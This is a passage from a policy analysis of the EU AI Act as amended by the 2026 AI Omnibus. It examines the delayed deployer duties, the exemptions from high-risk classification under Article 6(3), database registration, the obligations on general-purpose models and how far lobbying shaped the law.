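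The argument about standards is stronger for providers than for deployers. A company that has to show that its system is accurate and robust needs something to test it against, but a city can tell a claimant that software has scored her claim without a technical standard. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) does depend on information from the provider and a template from the Commission's AI Office, but neither obviously requires a 16-month delay.

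The delay also permanently exempts more systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. This exemption was already in the 2024 Act, but the later date extends it to systems that reach the market in the additional 16 months. The Omnibus's preamble adds that if a provider sells one unit in time, it can keep selling the same model afterwards. EDRi warned that this gives companies a reason to rush systems onto the market. If the employer's software is on sale before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the employer may never have to tell applicants about it under the Act. The city would have to comply by 2 August 2030, because systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline.

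The Omnibus kept FRIAs despite industry pressure to remove them, but changed how deployers can complete them. Where a data protection impact assessment already meets one of the requirements, the deployer may refer to it or copy the relevant part. The coalition accepted that this could avoid duplicate work, but feared that deployers would treat the data protection assessment as a substitute. Such assessments tend to concentrate on data security, while a system can also harm people through automation itself or through non-personal data. Deployers must still cover anything the earlier assessment left out, but how well this works in practice will depend largely on the AI Office's template and on whether regulators check.

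The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Deployers must now take measures to support employees' understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The coalition argued that this could lead to poorer FRIAs and leave welfare staff less able to question a system's output.

Article 77 has also changed. It gives equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights access to documents that companies and agencies must keep under the Act. In the 2024 version, these bodies could request the documents themselves and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They must now ask that authority, which obtains the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. The coalition expected this to cause delays and weaken independent oversight, especially of the police. But the new text requires the authority to act "without undue delay",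 preserves any direct powers these bodies have under other laws, and is no longer limited to high-risk systems in the listed areas.

People and organisations have had the right to complain since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can also act on complaints about the systems it supervises, such as those built into the largest online platforms. As of December 2026, complaints can concern only rules already in force, such as the bans and the duty to disclose chatbots. Article 77 has also applied since August, and representative actions have been possible since 27 July. FRIAs, notice to affected people and the accessibility requirement will not apply to systems in the listed areas until December 2027.

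It is less clear whether registration and the right to an explanation apply yet. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 49 and 86, so formally both have applied since August. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk has been postponed. The exemption for systems already on the market also suggests that the two articles do not yet apply in practice. A claimant who asks the city for an explanation today would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR, which gives people some rights over fully automated decisions.

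## Who decides what counts as high-risk, and the rules for general-purpose models

Most of the duties described so far apply only to high-risk systems. If a hiring program falls outside that category, the employer does not have to tell applicants about it or explain its role in a decision. The coalition's last two demands dealt with the rule for classifying systems as high-risk and with the developers of general-purpose AI.

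### Four versions of Article 6

The Commission's original rule treated every listed use as high-risk. That is easy to check, but it also covers trivial tools. Recruitment is on the list, so a program that emails applicants to confirm their forms were received could have needed the same risk management, documentation and compliance check as one that chooses whom to interview.

The governments wanted to exempt such tools. In November 2022 their ambassadors approved a text that put what the Council of the EU called an "additional horizontal layer" on top of the list. A listed system would not be subject to the high-risk rules if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action in question. The Commission would have had a year after the Act's entry into force to specify what that meant. The coalition's objection to an "additional layer" uses nearly the same words, so it was probably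 aimed at both institutions.

Under the Parliament's version, a listed system counted as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm, judged by factors such as severity, probability and duration. A provider that thought its system did not pose such a risk had to send its reasons to a national authority, which had three months to object. Providers that put a misclassified system on sale before that deadline could face fines. The coalition's complaint that developers would decide "without accountability or oversight" therefore overstated the problem with the Parliament's version, though the test was vague.

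Under the adopted Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing a drafted text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. It must not be meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
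- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health or reliability.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, register it in the EU database and show the reasoning to authorities on request. The negotiators dropped the Parliament's three-month review, so no authority has to check the claim before the system is sold. An authority can investigate later if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

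The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission released a draft on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by adding human oversight or by splitting a product into parts that look harmless separately.

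The draft also treats the four conditions as the whole test, without separately assessing whether the risk is significant. This partly addresses the coalition's warning that companies would decide for themselves whether a risk was "significant" enough, although companies still decide whether their own product meets one of the conditions.

The coalition had predicted that this kind of discretion would lead to self-regulation and encourage larger companies to under-classify their systems. Companies do have an incentive to under-classify, because an exemption frees the provider from nearly all the high-risk rules and its customers from the duties of deployers. The European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* includes a suggestion for a stronger check from Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. Providers would have to submit a fundamental rights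 impact assessment to prove that a system was not high-risk.

The demand to remove the extra test was not met. Compared with the Parliament's version, the adopted exemption has clearer limits but weaker oversight.

### A CV formatter and a candidate ranker

Suppose an employer is considering two products. One copies the education and work history from each CV into a standard form. The other compares CVs with the job description and ranks the applicants. Both are for recruitment, so both are on the list, and each provider has to work out whether the exemption applies.

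The formatter does one limited task and leaves the judgement to the recruiter. *Employment*, the European Commission's page of worked examples, describes a similar tool that organises CV information in a searchable database and treats it as exempt. The formatter's maker can write down its reasoning, register the product and sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements.

The ranker is high-risk because its output affects who gets an interview, so it meets none of the four conditions for exemption. Scoring people's suitability for a job is also profiling, which would rule out the exemption anyway. The recruiter's ability to override the ranking doesn't change this, because recruiters can also do so in the Commission's example of a high-risk ranking tool.

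Products between these two are harder to classify. Suppose the formatter's maker adds a feature that marks some CVs as "less useful". Under the draft guidelines, such a label is a value judgement, so the task is no longer a narrow procedural one. But the maker has to recognise this itself and reclassify the product. If it doesn't, the employer may never tell applicants about the software, and applicants who don't know about it are unlikely to complain.

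### What the AI Omnibus changed

Outsiders can find doubtful exemptions mainly through the public database. Neither the Council's nor the Parliament's position had required exempted systems to appear there. Negotiators added this requirement during the trilogues, and the coalition mentioned it in the status report that Amnesty International published.

In the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed deleting the registration requirement. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning, and authorities could still have requested it. But as EDRi pointed out, the authorities would not necessarily have known which providers to ask. The Parliament and the Council kept the requirement, and the preamble to the law they adopted describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

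The adopted law shortens the public entry for exempted systems by deleting points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII. In the 2024 Act, point 7 required providers to briefly summarise the grounds for the exemption, and point 9 required them to list the member states where the system was available. EDRi is therefore right that providers no longer have to enter the reasons or the countries. But point 6 remains, so they must still name the condition they rely on for the exemption.

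A journalist who looks up the CV formatter will find out who makes it, what it is for and which exemption its maker claims, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks. She will not see the argument for that claim or learn whether the product is on sale in her country. Entries for exempted systems in policing, migration and border control go into the closed section.

The Omnibus also narrowed the other route into the high-risk category, which covers regulated products and their safety components. A component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. Lift software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would count, but software that only shortens waiting times normally would not. EDRi worried that companies would present risky systems as tools for efficiency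 or convenience.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have many uses, so a list of sensitive uses does not cover them well. If the law placed no duties on the developers of these models, a small firm that built a hiring tool on a large company's model might have to answer for choices only the large company made.

The Council's 2022 text would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had specified how in a later act. According to the Council's note, this would leave member states "the final say". The Parliament's text put its rules in the AI Act itself. All developers of foundation models would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to check their training data, involve independent experts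 in evaluating the model and register it.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules of this kind. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. The Parliament insisted on binding rules, and in December the negotiators agreed on two tiers.

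The lower tier covers all providers of general-purpose models. They must:

- document how they trained and tested the model;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model falls into the upper tier.

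The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text used in training). A model with 300 billion parameters trained on six trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The Commission can also add models on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them.

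Providers in the upper tier must also evaluate their models, including by trying to make them fail, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. In a December 2023 comment included in the European AI Fund's collection, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties noted that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was then above the threshold, although Google had not disclosed its figure for Gemini. Developers have since trained many models above the threshold.

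These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's exclusive supervision to most AI systems developed by the same corporate group as the model they are built on.

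The Commission recommends a voluntary Code of Practice as a way to comply. The code's main limitation, according to Tristan Marcelin's timeline *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, last updated October 2026), is that following it does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official harmonised standard does. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

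The demand on general-purpose AI was partly met. Developers have clear obligations, and the small firm with the hiring tool is entitled to information about the model it uses. But the firm still has to carry out the risk management and other high-risk duties itself. The Parliament had wanted the model's developer to reduce the model's risks, but the Act does not require this below the upper tier. The Omnibus may help slightly because it introduced EU-wide maximum fines for companies that fail to cooperate as required when others build high-risk systems with their technology, though the duty to cooperate has been postponed.

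### Who influenced the law

The coalition stated as fact that the exemption in Article 6 resulted from corporate lobbying, but neither the July statement nor the later status report contains evidence for this. On 30 November 2022 BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of employers, commended the Council's decisions on classifying high-risk systems, although it remained "gravely troubled" by the law's overall direction. But the ambassadors had already approved the Council's text on 18 November, so this document shows that industry liked the result, but not who had asked for it.

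In a 2022 paper to EU officials, which *TIME* magazine obtained and reported on in June 2023, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The Parliament's text did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default. This was the outcome OpenAI wanted, but that alone does not prove that its paper influenced the Parliament.

EDRi's complaint about industry's role in the Omnibus is hard to check, because the law's preamble cites consultations with "stakeholders" without naming them. EDRi also alleged that the Commission had made little use of the Advisory Forum, which the Act created to advise it. It blamed pressure from industry and the German government for the special treatment of machinery.

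Civil society groups claimed successes too. After the December 2023 deal, AlgorithmWatch, one of the statement's drafters, credited civil society advocacy with securing the fundamental rights impact assessments and the transparency duties for deployers. The European AI Fund, which published this reaction, also praised the groups' work, but it funds many of them and so has an interest in their success.

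The version of the statement that Amnesty International published links to earlier coalition papers, including proposed amendments on users' obligations from February 2022 and a paper on the database from April 2022. By November 2022, the Council's text required some public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems. The Parliament added impact assessments in June 2023. The coalition's early work could have influenced both decisions, but the July 2023 statement came too late to do so.

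The Council's text also let any "natural or legal person" complain about a breach of the Act, and Article 85 uses the same words. Article 85 gives public interest organisations a broader right to complain than the Parliament's version did, so this change probably came from the governments, whose text included it seven months before the coalition demanded it.

EDRi reported that civil society had "pushed hard" in 2026 to keep the registration requirement for exempted systems. The Commission had proposed deleting the requirement, and the Parliament and the Council refused. Influence is more plausible in this case, but the outcome does not show how much the campaign contributed to their decision.

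No direct evidence links any provision of the Act specifically to the July 2023 statement. The most likely candidate is the original requirement to register exempted systems, because it was in neither negotiating position and addressed the coalition's complaint about a lack of oversight. But the coalition had asked for the exemption to be removed, and the negotiators may have added the requirement simply to replace the Parliament's three-month review.
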